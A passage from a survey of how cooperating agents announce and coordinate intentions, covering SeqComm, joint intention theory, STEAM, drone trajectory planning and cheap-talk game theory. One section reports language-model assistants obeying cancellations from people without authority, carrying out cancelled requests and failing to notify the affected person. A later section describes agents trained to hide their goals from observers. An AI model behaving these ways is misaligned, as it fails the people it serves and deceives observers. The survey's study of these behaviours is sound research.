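The controls show how much of this came from the learned structure. Agents in one control announced their intended actions down a fixed line, and agents in another used a randomly drawn forest. Both beat silent agents in StarCraft, but the learned forest did best, followed by the line and then the random forest. In the hunt with a penalty of 2.25, the line learned faster at first but finished lower than the learned forest, and the random forest's results fluctuated widely. Agents that shared intentions both ways through attention failed altogether. So any stable order gives most of the benefit over two-way sharing, and learning the order adds to it.

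### How SeqComm chooses an order

In SeqComm, the method that Ding and colleagues introduced in 2022, agents rank themselves by simulating what would happen if each of them went first. Ding, Liu and colleagues, in *Multi-Agent Coordination via Multi-Level Communication* (2024), set out the latest version. Before each action, the agents go through a negotiation phase and a launching phase:

1. Each agent encodes its observation and sends the result to all the others.
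2. Each agent imagines going first. It picks an action from the pooled observations alone, then runs through the other agents in a random order and predicts each one's action given the actions before it. It can do so because all agents run copies of the same network. A world model predicts the next observations, and the simulation continues for H steps.
3. A critic estimates the long-run reward of the simulated future. The agent repeats the simulation with several random orders and averages the results.
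4. The agents exchange these averages, and the one with the highest goes first. With that place fixed, the others repeat the comparison for second place, and so on down.
5. In the launching phase, the first agent draws its real action and sends it to everyone below. The second draws its action knowing the first, and the rest follow in turn. Then all of them act at the same moment.

Kim and colleagues use imagined trajectories as messages. After the simulation in step 2 of SeqComm, the other agents instead receive only a number that rates an agent's intention, which is what it would do if it did not have to adapt to anyone. The actions they receive later are final.

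The joint policy now has a different form from that of silent agents. Writing o for the pooled observations and a¹, …, aⁿ for the actions in order of rank,

π(a | o) = π₁(a¹ | o) × π₂(a² | o, a¹) × … × πₙ(aⁿ | o, a¹, …, aⁿ⁻¹)

At the crossing, the first robot can choose its action by tossing a fair coin, and the second can then do the opposite of what the first chose. The joint policy gives each good outcome a probability of one half and the collision a probability of zero, which no pair of independent policies can do.

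Ding and colleagues prove that training with this kind of policy steadily improves the team's reward and converges for any order of agents, even one that changes at every time step. The proof assumes that agents are updated one at a time. While the other agents' policies stay fixed, the joint policy changes only through that one agent's policy, so a gain for the agent is also a gain for the team. Each update must also be small, so the training algorithm limits how far a policy can change. Their experiments don't quite meet these conditions, because all the agents share one network and an update made for one agent changes the others too.

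A second result concerns the world model that produces the ranking. If its predictions are off by at most ε_m at each step (measured as the largest difference in probability for any event), and the agents' policies have shifted by a total of ε_π since the model's data was collected, the reward it predicts can fall short of the true reward by as much as

2γ r_max(ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1 − γ)² + 4 r_max ε_π/(1 − γ)

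where r_max is the largest reward in one step. With γ = 0.99 and unchanged policies, an error of just 0.001 allows a gap of about 20 r_max, a fifth of the most an agent team could ever earn. This is a worst case, but Ding and colleagues draw a practical warning from it: with a poor world model, the chosen order is almost the same as a random one.

### Why the order changes what agents learn

Steady improvement does not lead every team to the same place. A standard test of coordination called the climbing game shows why. Agent A picks a row, agent B picks a column, and both receive the score:

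| | b1 | b2 | b3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a1** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **a2** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **a3** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Two silent agents that start by choosing at random soon learn to avoid the best pair of actions. With a random partner, a1 averages −6.3 and a3 averages 1.7, while b1 averages −6.3 and b3 averages 3.7. The agents therefore settle on a3 and b3, which score 5. A then switches to a2, which scores 6 with b3, and B switches to b2, which scores 7 with a2. From there neither can gain by changing alone, and they never reach the best pair's score of 11. Researchers use the term "relative overgeneralisation" for this preference for actions that are safe with a poor partner.

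An order solves the game if the follower always gives the best reply. Whoever leads can then choose its first action and count on the follower to complete the 11. But the leader has to learn while the follower is still learning. Suppose the follower gives the best reply 60% of the time and otherwise picks at random. The leader's average scores are then:

| Leader | First action | Second action | Third action |
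|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 4.1 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| **B** | 4.1 | 1.1 | 5.1 |

If A leads, it learns to play a1 and the pair gets 11, but if B leads, it learns to play b3, A replies with a2, and the pair gets only 6. B's preference for b3 can reinforce itself, because once B stops playing b1, A gets no more practice in replying to it. As leader, A still prefers a1 when the follower replies at random up to 43% of the time, while B prefers b1 only when the follower does so up to 33% of the time.

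Ding and colleagues test the same effect with a different table, whose rows are 12, 6, 6; −6, 8, 0; and −6, 0, 8. Here A's first action scores at least 6 whatever B does, so A has no reason to avoid it while B is still learning. Over ten training runs, pairs in which A led reached the best score of 12, while pairs in which B led or both chose at once tended to get stuck at lower scores. A separate policy that learned who should lead did better than having B lead or having both choose at once. That policy would be hard to use in a large team, since ten agents have more than 3.6 million possible orders and one central controller would have to choose among them at every step. SeqComm avoids this problem by using simulation to rank the agents.

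### What the tests of SeqComm found

Ding and colleagues first tested SeqComm on simple tasks with moving particles and on four StarCraft maps. Two competing methods, Intention Sharing and I2C, which learns which agents are worth contacting, won no StarCraft battles. The team attributes these results to MADDPG, the learning algorithm both methods use, so they are not evidence against sending imagined trajectories, as Intention Sharing does. The study of the leader-follower forest avoided this problem by running Intention Sharing's messages on the same kind of algorithm as its own method.

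For the 2024 version, the researchers moved to nine maps of a revised StarCraft benchmark, with five agents a side, ten a side, or ten against eleven. The revised maps vary more from battle to battle than the originals, which had allowed some success without cooperation. The researchers made them harder by cutting the agents' sight range from 9 to 3 and hiding all information about allies. Over five runs per map, SeqComm won more often than TarMAC, and both won more often than agents that did not communicate. A local version, in which agents communicate only with those nearby, won less often than the full version but needed far fewer messages. Win rates rose steadily with the communication range.

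The local version of SeqComm beat two controls on every map. One control removed the announced actions and left only the shared observations, and the other had agents announce their actions in an order redrawn at random at every step. But on most maps, the random-order agents did worse than the agents that announced no actions.

In the 2022 experiments, by contrast, fixed and random orders both beat TarMAC in most tasks. The 2024 comparison is more informative because its control removes only the announcements, whereas TarMAC differs from SeqComm in its whole design. The 2024 result is also consistent with the forest study, in which a random forest beat agents that shared neither intentions nor observations. Announcing in an arbitrary order seems to be better than sharing nothing but can be worse than sharing observations alone.

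Random orders may do badly because the wrong agent leads, as in the climbing game, or because each agent struggles to learn a policy that works in every position when its position changes for no reason it can observe. SeqComm's order also changes during a battle, but it depends on the situation, so the network can learn what a given position implies. Only a test of a well-tuned fixed order on the same nine maps could separate the two explanations, and the 2024 controls do not include one.

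Later work keeps the order and changes how agents learn within it. *Backpropagation Through Agents* (2024) addresses a weakness visible in the climbing game: later agents give earlier ones no feedback about how they decide. Its training method sends this feedback backward along the chain of actions, so a leader can adjust to how its followers are learning to respond. The method outperforms earlier ones in matrix games, StarCraft, simulated football and robot bodies with several controllers. *Multi-Agent Decision-Focused Learning via Value-Aware Sequential Communication* (2026) builds directly on SeqComm. Its agents also generate messages in priority order, and it trains each message to improve the receiver's decision, whereas many methods train messages to carry as much information as possible. It reports substantial gains over its baselines.

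### Revising announcements over several rounds

Agents can also do without a leader if they revise their intentions over several rounds before acting, as Vyaltsev and colleagues' agents do in the corridor.

Qu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Variational Policy Propagation for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe a method of this kind that they first called Intention Propagation. It rests on the assumption that each agent's reward depends only on its own action and those of its neighbours, as with traffic lights on a road grid. They prove that the best joint policy, if the agents also get some credit for acting unpredictably, then has the form

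π*(a | s) = (1/Z) exp( Σᵢ ψᵢ(s, aᵢ, actions of i's neighbours) )

where ψᵢ scores each combination of actions in a neighbourhood and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Drawing a joint action from this formula is too slow for large teams. The agents instead look for the set of separate policies qᵢ that comes closest to it. When neighbours affect each other in pairs, the closest set satisfies

log qᵢ(aᵢ) = cᵢ + ψᵢ(aᵢ) + Σⱼ E[ ψᵢⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ) ], with aⱼ drawn from qⱼ

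Here cᵢ is a constant, and the sum runs over i's neighbours. An agent adds its own preference for an action to the average effect of its neighbours' current policies on that action. It then sends its revised policy to its neighbours, who do the same. In practice, neural networks learn both the update and a compact encoding of the policies. Qu and colleagues find that two rounds of this exchange are enough in most tasks.

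The crossing shows what this procedure can't do. Let q be the probability that a robot goes and q′ its estimate for the other robot. With the crossing's scores in place of ψ, and a weight β for how much the score counts against unpredictability, the update is

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(1 − 3q′)))

Two identical robots always have the same q. At β = 1, q settles near 0.43. Each robot then draws its action independently, so they score 0.31, while the joint policy they are trying to approximate would score 0.74. At β = 5, a q that starts at 0.5 moves to 0.08 and then to 0.98, so both robots are almost certain to go after two rounds and almost certain to wait after a third. The original failure recurs every round. A trained update could damp these swings, but it could not make the robots' probabilities differ.

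Traffic lights rarely face such ties, since each observes different traffic. Qu and colleagues simulated up to 1,225 lights and scored each method by negative average travel time. With 100 lights, their method scored −465, while DGN, which shares observations but not plans between neighbours, scored −1,210. With 1,225 lights, their method scored about −569 and the runner-up about −4,660. This large gap suggests that the other methods largely failed to train at this scale. The result with 100 lights is better evidence about sharing plans, although DGN's score varied widely between runs (standard deviation 419).

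In *Learning Multi-Agent Intention-Aware Communication for Optimal Multi-Order Execution in Finance* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), agents exchange actual choices instead of probabilities. Each agent must buy or sell a set amount of one stock within a day, and they all share one cash account. Buying uses up cash and selling replenishes it, so the account can run out if the agents all buy early. At each step, every agent picks an intended action (how much of its order to trade now), sends it to the others, and picks again after reading theirs. They repeat this for K rounds, then execute their latest choices.

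The training gives each round its own share of the credit. If aᵏ is the set of intended actions after round k, that round's credit is

Q(s, aᵏ) − Q(s, aᵏ⁻¹)

with Q(s, a⁰) set to 0. The shares add up to Q(s, aᴷ), the value of what the agents actually do. An early round therefore earns credit for moving the team towards a better joint action even though nobody executes its result. A learned model estimates Q for the actions that the agents only considered.

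The team tested the method on three periods each of Chinese and US stock data. These are the results for the first Chinese period, with the gain measured against the day's average price in basis points (hundredths of a percent):

| | Time with no cash left | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| **Each order traded separately (PPO)** | 40.4% | 21.6 |
| **TarMAC** | 2.6% | 22.5 |
| **Intention Sharing** | 3.0% | 21.2 |
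| **Revised intentions, TarMAC's message channel** | 1.2% | 28.4 |

Intention Sharing did no better here than TarMAC, which shares only observations. Fang and colleagues blame its one-step message delay and the difficulty of forecasting a noisy market. Revised intentions and TarMAC are better matched for comparison, since both use the same kind of channel. Revision gained more than TarMAC in all six periods, by 1.2 to 5.9 basis points. Some of this advantage may come from the extra training signal in each round rather than from the messages.

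The gain rose with the number of rounds up to three and then levelled off, while the intended actions changed less and less from one round to the next. That convergence matters because each agent makes its last choice after the last message, so the others never receive it. If agents were still changing their intended actions at that point, the final actions could conflict as the two robots' did.

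### The cost of waiting and the need for a tie-breaker

Either remedy delays the moment at which agents can act. In a line of n agents, the last one must wait for n − 1 messages to arrive one after another. The full version of SeqComm adds one exchange of observations and up to n − 1 exchanges to settle the ranking. The exchanges that must take place in sequence are then:

| | Exchanges before acting | What separates tied agents |
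|---|---|---|
| **Fixed line of n agents** | n − 1 | Their places in the line |
| **Leader-follower forest** | Limited by the depth of the trees (3 in the control tests) | Learned dependence weights |
| **SeqComm, full version** | Up to 2n − 1 | Simulated values of going first |
| **Intention Propagation** | 2 or 3 | Differences in what they observe |
| **Revised trading intentions** | 3 | Random draws in each round |

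For ten agents, the full version of SeqComm can need 19 exchanges. If each took 20 milliseconds, the agents would wait 380 milliseconds, which is too long for cars that choose an action every 100 milliseconds. The traders' system has a minute to decide on 1,000 orders and does so within 50 milliseconds, but it runs on a single machine, so its messages never cross a network.

Shallower structures reduce the delay. Liu and colleagues reattach any agent below a set depth to a leader higher up. This saved considerable time, but when the depth limit was too shallow, the agents lost the benefit of sharing intentions. In SeqComm's local version, neighbours exchange their values only once, and each agent waits for the neighbours whose values are higher than its own. This ordering prevents agents from waiting for each other in a circle, unless two values are exactly equal. Besides being slow, a long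 chain is fragile, because one lost or late message delays every agent below it.

An order also requires some difference between the agents. Two identical robots with identical views of the crossing will compute the same value for going first, so that value can't rank them. Identity numbers would break the tie, but they would also make the announcement unnecessary here, because the robots could simply follow a rule such as "number 1 goes." An order is more useful than such a rule when agents face many kinds of tie, because the same order applies to all of them and the rule covers only the situation its designer had in mind.

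Robots without identity numbers can announce at random until they differ, like the coin-tossing agents in the corridor. They are still tied after K rounds with probability 2⁻ᴷ, so they need two rounds on average. If the delay from each round subtracts c points, they average 1 − 2c, compared with 1 − c when an agreed leader announces once. The coin tosses must be independent, because two copies of a program that start their random number generators from the same seed will match in every round.

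The robots can save most of those rounds by sending more random bits at once. Suppose each robot attaches a random whole number from 1 to 256 to its announcement. The robot with the higher number keeps its announced action and the other adapts. A single exchange leaves a tie only once in 256 meetings, the same as eight rounds of coin tosses. Simultaneous announcements are therefore safe for two robots if the messages also settle which robot must keep its announced action. With a third robot, one exchange is not enough, because the second-ranked robot's announcement is out of date once it adapts to the first, and the third has to wait for a new one.

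## Keeping to an announced plan or withdrawing it

An agent that announces only its next action has little time to change its mind. In SeqComm, for example, the announcement binds it for a single time step. A plan covers many steps, though, and the agent learns new things while carrying it out. Suppose robot 1 announces that it will take the left aisle and reach the loading dock in ten steps, and robot 2 sets off to meet it there. At step 3, robot 1 finds a pallet blocking the aisle. If it turns to another job without telling anyone, robot 2 waits at the dock for nothing. If it keeps to the plan, neither robot gets anything done. The robots need rules for when one may drop its plan and whom it must tell.

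### Joint intentions

*Teamwork* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991) begins by contrasting ordinary traffic with a convoy. Drivers in traffic act at the same time and obey the same signs, but they are not a team. Members of a convoy take on some extra work, which lets the group survive certain failures and misunderstandings.

*On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) gives the formal version, using two cars. Driver A leads driver B until B knows the way home. Suppose each simply intends to play their part for as long as the other does, and both know this. If A realises that they don't know where B lives, and so can't lead B home, nothing in the arrangement stops A from speeding off. The convoy can also fail when neither driver gives up. If B pulls over with engine trouble, A may conclude that B now knows the way and drive on.

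The theory therefore defines a commitment that outlasts one member's private discovery. Two agents have a joint persistent goal to achieve p under these conditions:

- They mutually believe that p is not yet true. (Each believes it, believes that the other believes it, and so on.)
- They mutually believe that both want p to become true.
- They go on mutually believing that each holds p as a "weak goal" until they mutually believe that p is true, that it never will be, or that the reason for pursuing it has gone.

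An agent holds p as a weak goal if it is still trying to achieve p, or if it has found out that p is achieved, impossible or irrelevant and is trying to make that mutually believed. So robot 1 may give up on an impossible meeting, but it then has the new goal of letting robot 2 know.

Robot 2 must keep heading for the dock until it hears otherwise, even if it suspects that robot 1 has quit. Levesque and colleagues argue that this is rational because robot 2 can count on a message if its work becomes pointless, and because no joint effort would last if agents quit at the first doubt. The argument relies on the message getting through, and the theory assumes that agents can always reach mutual belief, which they can't do over an unreliable channel. Robot 1 does not know that its message arrived unless robot 2 confirms it, robot 2 does not know that the confirmation arrived, and no number of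 further confirmations can establish mutual belief.

### Commitments and conventions

Jennings (1993), in *Commitments and conventions*, objects that this definition combines commitments, which are pledges to do something, with conventions, which are rules for when to reconsider a pledge and what to do then. He argues that a designer should be able to choose the two separately. Cohen and Levesque build one convention into the meaning of commitment, so their theory cannot describe a team that makes the same pledges under different rules.

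One of Jennings's sample conventions is for agents with little bandwidth. An agent drops a commitment once it has met it, can no longer meet it or no longer has a reason to. If it has met the commitment, it tells every agent with a related commitment. Otherwise, it always tells the agents that cannot succeed unless the commitment is met, but it tells those that would merely have benefited only if there is bandwidth to spare. Robot 2 would get a message because the meeting needs both robots, but a third robot that had planned to follow robot 1 down a cleared aisle might not.

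The minimum is stricter for members of a team, who must each tell all the others if their commitment to the goal, or to pursuing it with this team, changes. Jennings's own model, joint responsibility, also separates the goal from the plan. If the agreed plan fails, the agents drop it and look for another. They change the team only if the present members can't find a new plan, and give up the goal only if no team can. So if an aisle were blocked, robot 1 would drop its route but keep the goal of meeting at the dock.

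An agent that announces less detail also has less to withdraw. If robot 1 had promised only to reach the dock by step 10, it could have switched aisles without sending a message, as long as it still arrived on time. Jennings describes an earlier system in which agents shared plans and reported only significant deviations, because reporting every small change could set off a chain of further changes across the group.

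### When a change is worth announcing

Tambe's *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (1997) applied joint intentions to simulated helicopter pilots for military training. The pilots had previously followed coordination plans written for particular situations, and they failed whenever something unforeseen happened. In one exercise, the commander flew home alone after a battle and abandoned the rest of the company. In another, the company waited indefinitely for a report from a scout that had crashed.

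Tambe's system, STEAM, replaced these plans with about 300 general rules. To begin a team activity, the leader broadcasts a request and every member confirms. If the confirmations do not arrive in time, the leader repeats the request. Before ending the activity, an agent must tell the team why. For example, a pilot that spots an enemy tank broadcasts that the flight plan is over and gives the tank's position so the others can evade it.

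Announcing the start and end of every activity would take a great many messages. The theory requires mutual belief, however, and teammates may already know the news from what they can see. A STEAM agent therefore sends a message only if

τ × C_mt > C_c

where τ is the probability that the team does not already know, C_mt is the loss if teammates act on the old plan, and C_c is the cost of the message. If τ is 0.3, the loss is 20 and the message costs 1, silence has an expected cost of 6, so the agent should send it. With these costs, it should stay silent only if τ is 5% or less. In clear weather the pilots do not announce that they have passed a waypoint, since everyone can see it and little depends on it. They do announce a tank, even though the others have probably seen it too, because the loss would be so large.

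Sometimes an agent isn't sure that its news ends the plan. Let δ be the probability that it does, and C_n the cost of calling off a plan needlessly. The agent should then call off the plan only if

δ × τ × C_mt > C_c + (1 − δ) × C_n

With the same numbers, δ = 0.5 and C_n = 8, the left side is 3 and the right side is 5, so the agent should not call off the plan. STEAM also lets the agent warn the team that the plan is under threat. A warning doesn't cancel the plan, so C_n falls to zero, but it helps the team less than a definite message. If that shortfall adds 1 point to the right side, the total there is 2, which is less than 3, so the warning is worth sending.

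Tambe compared teams of four helicopters under six sets of conditions. The team that used the cost rule completed its mission in all six. So did a team that always communicated, but it sent 10 to 20 times as many messages. A team that communicated only when the stakes were high got stuck on the way to the battle even in normal conditions. On a transport mission, a near-silent team managed with one or two messages until Tambe changed the scenario so that the transport helicopters arrived late. The tests are better evidence for communicating selectively than for any precise threshold, since STEAM rated probabilities only as low, medium or high and its designers supplied the costs.

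The rule also assumes that messages arrive. If only a fraction r of them do, a message saves r × τ × C_mt on average. At r = 1/2, the first message in the example is worth 3 points. If no reply comes, a second is worth 1.5, because the chance that the teammate doesn't know has fallen to 0.15. A third would be worth 0.75, less than its cost of 1, so the agent should stop after two messages, which leaves a 7.5% chance that the teammate still doesn't know.

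### Changing course when messages arrive late

A 7.5% chance of a mid-air collision is unacceptable, even if the same chance of a missed meeting may be acceptable. In *Robust MADER*, Kondo, Tordesillas and colleagues (2022) present a planner for drones that share their planned trajectories over a slow network. Their earlier planner, MADER, checks a new trajectory against those it has received, looks briefly for messages that arrived during the check, then announces the trajectory and starts flying it. If another drone's trajectory arrives a moment later, the two drones may already be on a collision course.

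In Robust MADER, a drone changes its trajectory as follows:

1. It keeps flying its committed trajectory while it computes a new one that avoids every trajectory it has received.
2. It checks the new trajectory against any that arrived during the computation, and starts again if it finds a conflict.
3. It broadcasts the new trajectory as a proposal but stays on the old one. The other drones must now avoid both.
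4. For a fixed waiting time, it goes on receiving messages and checking for conflicts. If it finds one, it discards the proposal and returns to step 1.
5. If it finds none, it switches to the new trajectory and broadcasts that it has done so.

This prevents collisions if the waiting time is at least as long as the longest possible delay. Suppose two drones propose conflicting trajectories, one slightly after the other. The earlier proposal reaches the later drone before that drone's waiting time ends, so at least one of them detects the conflict, and any drone that detects it stays on its old path. Unlike the two robots at the crossing, a drone that withdraws its proposal falls back on a path that the others are already avoiding.

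Kondo, Figueroa and colleagues (2023), in *Robust MADER*, an extended version of the work, proved this guarantee and ran 100 simulations at each of five delays. Ten drones had to swap places across a circle. The table gives the share of runs without a collision:

| Delay added to each message | 0 ms | 50 ms | 100 ms | 200 ms | 300 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MADER** | 95% | 92% | 87% | 72% | 70% |
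| **Robust MADER** | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

MADER had collisions even with no added delay because the simulated messages still took some time to arrive. EDG-Team, a method in which drones in crowded areas plan jointly, also stayed at 99% or 100%, so waiting is not the only way to get close to zero collisions.

The waiting makes drones slower. In simulations with ten moving obstacles and a delay of 50 ms, the average journey took 15.81 seconds with Robust MADER and 10.47 seconds with MADER. MADER was collision-free in 99% of these runs. A few of the simulations in the circle also ended in deadlock. In flights with six real drones, MADER produced seven potential collisions over five flights and Robust MADER produced none, but the average stop time rose from 2.5 seconds with MADER to 9.7 seconds with Robust MADER.

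The guarantee also requires a known maximum message delay. The real drones waited 50 ms, but when they communicated directly with each other, about a quarter of the delays were longer than that. They still did not collide, though there were too few flights to learn much about rare accidents. Robust MADER does not handle messages that never arrive, and waiting longer would not help.

### Being predictable or reacting to news

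How long an agent should keep to an old plan depends on how many points the team loses by waiting. Suppose a better plan would earn the team g more points per step, T steps remain, a warning takes d steps to arrive, and changing plans without warning loses m points. Keeping the old plan earns nothing extra, switching at once earns gT − m, and announcing the change and then waiting for the warning to arrive earns g(T − d). With g = 1, T = 10, d = 2 and m = 6, the three options earn 0, 4 and 8 extra points, so the agent should announce the change and wait.

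Waiting is better than switching immediately whenever gd is less than m. The agent would do better to switch at once if the warning took seven steps, or if each step on the old plan were very harmful. For example, if someone walks in front of a robot, it should brake first and tell its teammates afterwards.

Reconsidering a plan also takes time that an agent could spend acting. Jennings reports 1991 experiments by Kinny and Georgeff in which agents that never reconsidered their plans outperformed agents that readily reconsidered them, at every rate of environmental change tested. Still, more sophisticated rules for reconsidering became more valuable as the environment grew less predictable.

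### Training agents to be consistent

Learned agents usually have no such rule. Those that use Intention Sharing replan at every step, and those in *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* can also depart from a plan they have sent. This matters less when messages arrive promptly, because each new forecast replaces the last and the agent never has to withdraw anything, but when messages arrive late, the receivers act on plans that the sender has already dropped.

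Song, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *CoDe*, tested existing communication methods in StarCraft with messages about five steps late, and found that agents could do worse than if they had not communicated at all. Their own method trains each agent to send an "intent", a list of numbers that should remain useful for several steps. One part of the training compares the agent's next K actions with those that a prediction network works out from the intent. Another rewards intents that resemble the one from the step before. The receiver then reduces the weight α of a message that is Δt steps old:

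α̂ = α × γ_T^Δt

If γ_T were 0.8, a message five steps old would count for about a third as much as a new one. Song and colleagues report that their method outperformed the others in StarCraft, simulated football and a coordination task called Hallway, with and without delays.

When an agent acts against its stated intent, this training adjusts the intent to fit the action, which makes the messages consistent without directly making the agents keep to them. The policy may still become steadier as a side effect, because it reads its own message. To train follow-through directly, one could subtract a penalty λ from the reward whenever an agent's action differs from the one it announced. The agent would then break a plan only for a gain larger than λ, but it could also avoid the penalty by making vague announcements. The team's shared reward already includes the harm done when an agent surprises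 its teammates, but the agent may find it hard to trace a poor result back to a plan it changed several steps earlier.

Other methods make the promise binding. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025), agents with differing interests propose future actions, and the environment enforces the joint plan if every agent agrees to it. If any agent declines, all act freely. Enforcement prevents broken promises, but it also stops an agent from responding to new information that the plan did not allow for.

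*Minimizing Maximum Regret in Commitment Constrained Sequential Decision Making* (2017) leaves the agent more freedom. An agent might promise at least a given probability that a tool will be free by a certain time. The agent does not know which of several possible environments it is in, so its policy must meet this probability in all of them. Its actions can otherwise depend on what it observes, and the other agent can plan around the promised probability without knowing those actions.

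### Who may release an agent from a promise

In joint intention theory, an agent no longer has to pursue a goal that becomes impossible. A person may also release an agent from a promise. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six language models on who has the right to do this, with each model acting as an assistant to a workplace team. In a typical case, Alice asks the assistant to book a room once the agenda is final, and the assistant promises to do so. Later, someone cancels the request. Under the study's rule, only Alice, a person she has named, or someone authorised by the operator's policy can release the assistant, so being Alice's manager is not enough by itself.

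Without a written policy, Qwen3.8-27B wrongly dropped the promise in 89% of runs after a colleague of Alice's told it to, and gpt-6.1-sol did so in 83%. In some of these runs the models probably just forgot the promise, since they also dropped promises in 31% and 17% of runs when nobody had cancelled them. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B tended to make the opposite mistake. It still booked the room in 69% of runs after Alice herself had cancelled, often a few turns after acknowledging the cancellation.

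The remedies closely follow Jennings's distinction between commitments and conventions. A one-paragraph policy on who may cancel a promise works as a convention, and it largely stopped the two larger models from obeying the wrong person. It did little for models that carried out cancelled promises, and gpt-6-luna did this more often with the policy (49%) than without it (21%). Those models needed a record of the commitment itself. When the agents kept a ledger of their promises and whether each still stood, four of the five models tested stopped acting on cancelled promises. With both the policy and the ledger, gpt-6-luna handled 83% of cases correctly, compared with 49% with the policy alone.

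The models were also poor at telling people about a change. When someone Alice had named cancelled the booking, the assistant was right to drop it but still needed to tell Alice. Without a policy, no model told her in more than 19% of runs. With a policy that explicitly required telling her, the rate ranged from 16% for Qwen3.5-9B to 88% for gpt-6.1-sol.

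## Announcements between agents whose interests differ

Most of the agents described so far share a single reward, so an agent that misleads its teammates also lowers its own score. Suppose the two robots at the crossing belong to rival delivery companies. A robot that crosses first earns 1 point for its owner, a robot that waits earns nothing, and if they collide, each owner loses 1 point. Each robot earns the most by crossing first, so each has a reason to announce "I am going" to get the other to give way.

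Economists use the term cheap talk for messages that are free to send and bind nobody. A listener can often judge such an announcement by considering what the sender would gain from it. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) reject both the common view that communication generally leads to efficient outcomes and the common view that nobody should ever believe cheap talk.

### Two tests of an announcement

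Farrell and Rabin discuss two properties that make an announced action credible:

- It is self-committing if the sender would want to keep to it once the listener believed it.
- It is self-signalling if the sender would want the listener to believe it only when it was true.

The stag hunt, a standard game about trust, shows how the two can come apart. Two hunters each choose between a stag, which takes both of them to catch, and a hare, which either can catch alone. The game theorist Robert Aumann discussed a version in 1990 with these scores for each hunter:

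| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 9 | 0 |
| **Hunt hare** | 8 | 7 |

The announcement "stag" is self-committing, because a hunter whose partner hunts stag scores 9 by joining in and 8 by hunting hare. But it is not self-signalling, because a hunter who plans to hunt hare would also announce "stag", since that hunter scores 8 if the partner hunts stag and 7 otherwise. Aumann concluded that the partner learns nothing from the announcement.

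A hunter also needs to be quite confident that the partner will hunt stag before doing the same. If the partner hunts stag with probability q, hunting stag is worth 9q on average and hunting hare is worth 7 + q, so stag is the better choice only when q is above 7/8. Suppose half of all hunters intend to hunt stag and always say so, and a share h of the hare hunters falsely say the same. An announcement of "stag" is then true with probability 1/(1 + h), so it makes stag the listener's better choice only if fewer than one in seven hare hunters lie.

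Aumann's argument assumes that the sender has decided to hunt hare before speaking. A hunter who announces stag first and decides afterwards may expect the partner to believe the message. Hunting stag is then worth 9 points and hunting hare is worth 8. Designers of artificial agents can choose whether an agent decides before or after it speaks. In SeqComm, an agent draws its action before announcing it, so self-signalling would be the more important test if its agents had different interests.

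The result also depends on a one-point difference in the payoff table. If a lone hare hunter scored 7 instead of 8, hunting hare would score 7 whatever the partner did, and a hare hunter would gain nothing by lying.

### One speaker or two

*A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk* (Crawford, 1998) reviews how people behave in such games. In 1992, Russell Cooper and colleagues had people play a stag hunt in which choosing hare paid the same whatever the other player did. Without messages, nearly all pairs chose hare. When one player could announce a choice, about half the pairs reached the better outcome, in which both chose stag. When both players could announce, most pairs did. Both players need reassurance before risking stag, and a one-way announcement doesn't reassure the player who makes it.

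In earlier experiments, the same group used a game in which players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. One-way announcements worked far better than two-way ones in this game, because two players who each announce their own preferred outcome are no closer to agreeing.

The rival robots are in a similar position. If they can't communicate, the only stable behaviour that treats them alike is for each to go half the time, which earns each robot 0 on average. If only one may speak, it announces "I am going", and the other does best to wait. The speaker gets the point, so tossing a coin to decide who speaks would raise each robot's average to 1/2. If both announce "I am going", they face the same problem as when they couldn't communicate.

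People can also judge a partner by its past behaviour. In *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, people played three simple games with no information about their opponents, with cheap talk, or after seeing what their opponents did in the previous round. Cheap talk and observation both led to more cooperation and higher payoffs than no information, and which of the two worked better depended on the game.

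### Training an agent to reveal or hide its goal

An agent's movements can give away its intention even if it never sends a message. Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, train an agent to control how much its movements reveal. The agent knows which of two goals earns a reward, while an observer has to work this out by watching it. During training, the agent maximises

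J = E[r] + β × I(A; G | S)

Here r is the agent's own reward, and I(A; G | S) is the information that its action A carries about its goal G when the observer knows its state S. A positive β rewards the agent for revealing its goal, and a negative β penalises it. The training computes the information as

I(A; G | S) = E[ D( π_g(· | s) ‖ π₀(· | s) ) ]

where π_g is the agent's policy when it has goal g, π₀ is the average of its policies over both goals, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the agent always moves left for the left goal and right for the right goal, π₀ gives each move a probability of one half, and every move reveals one bit. If it moves up in both cases, it reveals nothing.

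In the main test, the goals were in the top corners of a 5 × 5 grid. An agent trained to reveal its goal turned towards it on the first move. An agent trained to hide its goal went up as far as it could before turning, which took no longer because both routes were equally short. The observer took about 30% longer to reach the goal when the agent hid it than when the agent revealed it. An agent trained without the extra term fell between the two, though closer to the revealing one.

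Agents also learned to hide their goals when doing so meant taking a longer route. In a second game, an agent needed a key to go through a door. It could take a nearby key that fitted only one door and so revealed its goal, or a more distant master key that fitted both. When penalized for revealing its goal, the agent learned to take the master key in about half of the training runs. The observer had reached the right door before the agent or at the same time in nearly every episode without the penalty, but did so in well under half with it.

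This training needs neither a model of the observer nor practice against one, but the designer must decide beforehand whether the observer will be a partner or a rival, since that determines the sign of β. The measure is also only an upper limit on what an observer can learn, and a simple observer may miss clues. The same formula could apply to announcements if A stood for a message, but Strouse and colleagues tested only movements.

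### Contracts that change the incentives

A penalty for breaking an announcement can also make it credible. In Aumann's stag hunt, a fine of slightly more than 1 point for announcing "stag" and then hunting hare would be enough. A liar whose partner believed the message would then score less than the 7 points an honest hare hunter gets when both hunt hare, so the announcement would become self-signalling.

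*Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) lets agents propose such payments themselves. One agent proposes a contract that moves reward between agents depending on the state and their actions, and it takes effect only if every agent accepts. The agents can still choose any action, whereas in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* the environment enforces an agreed plan.

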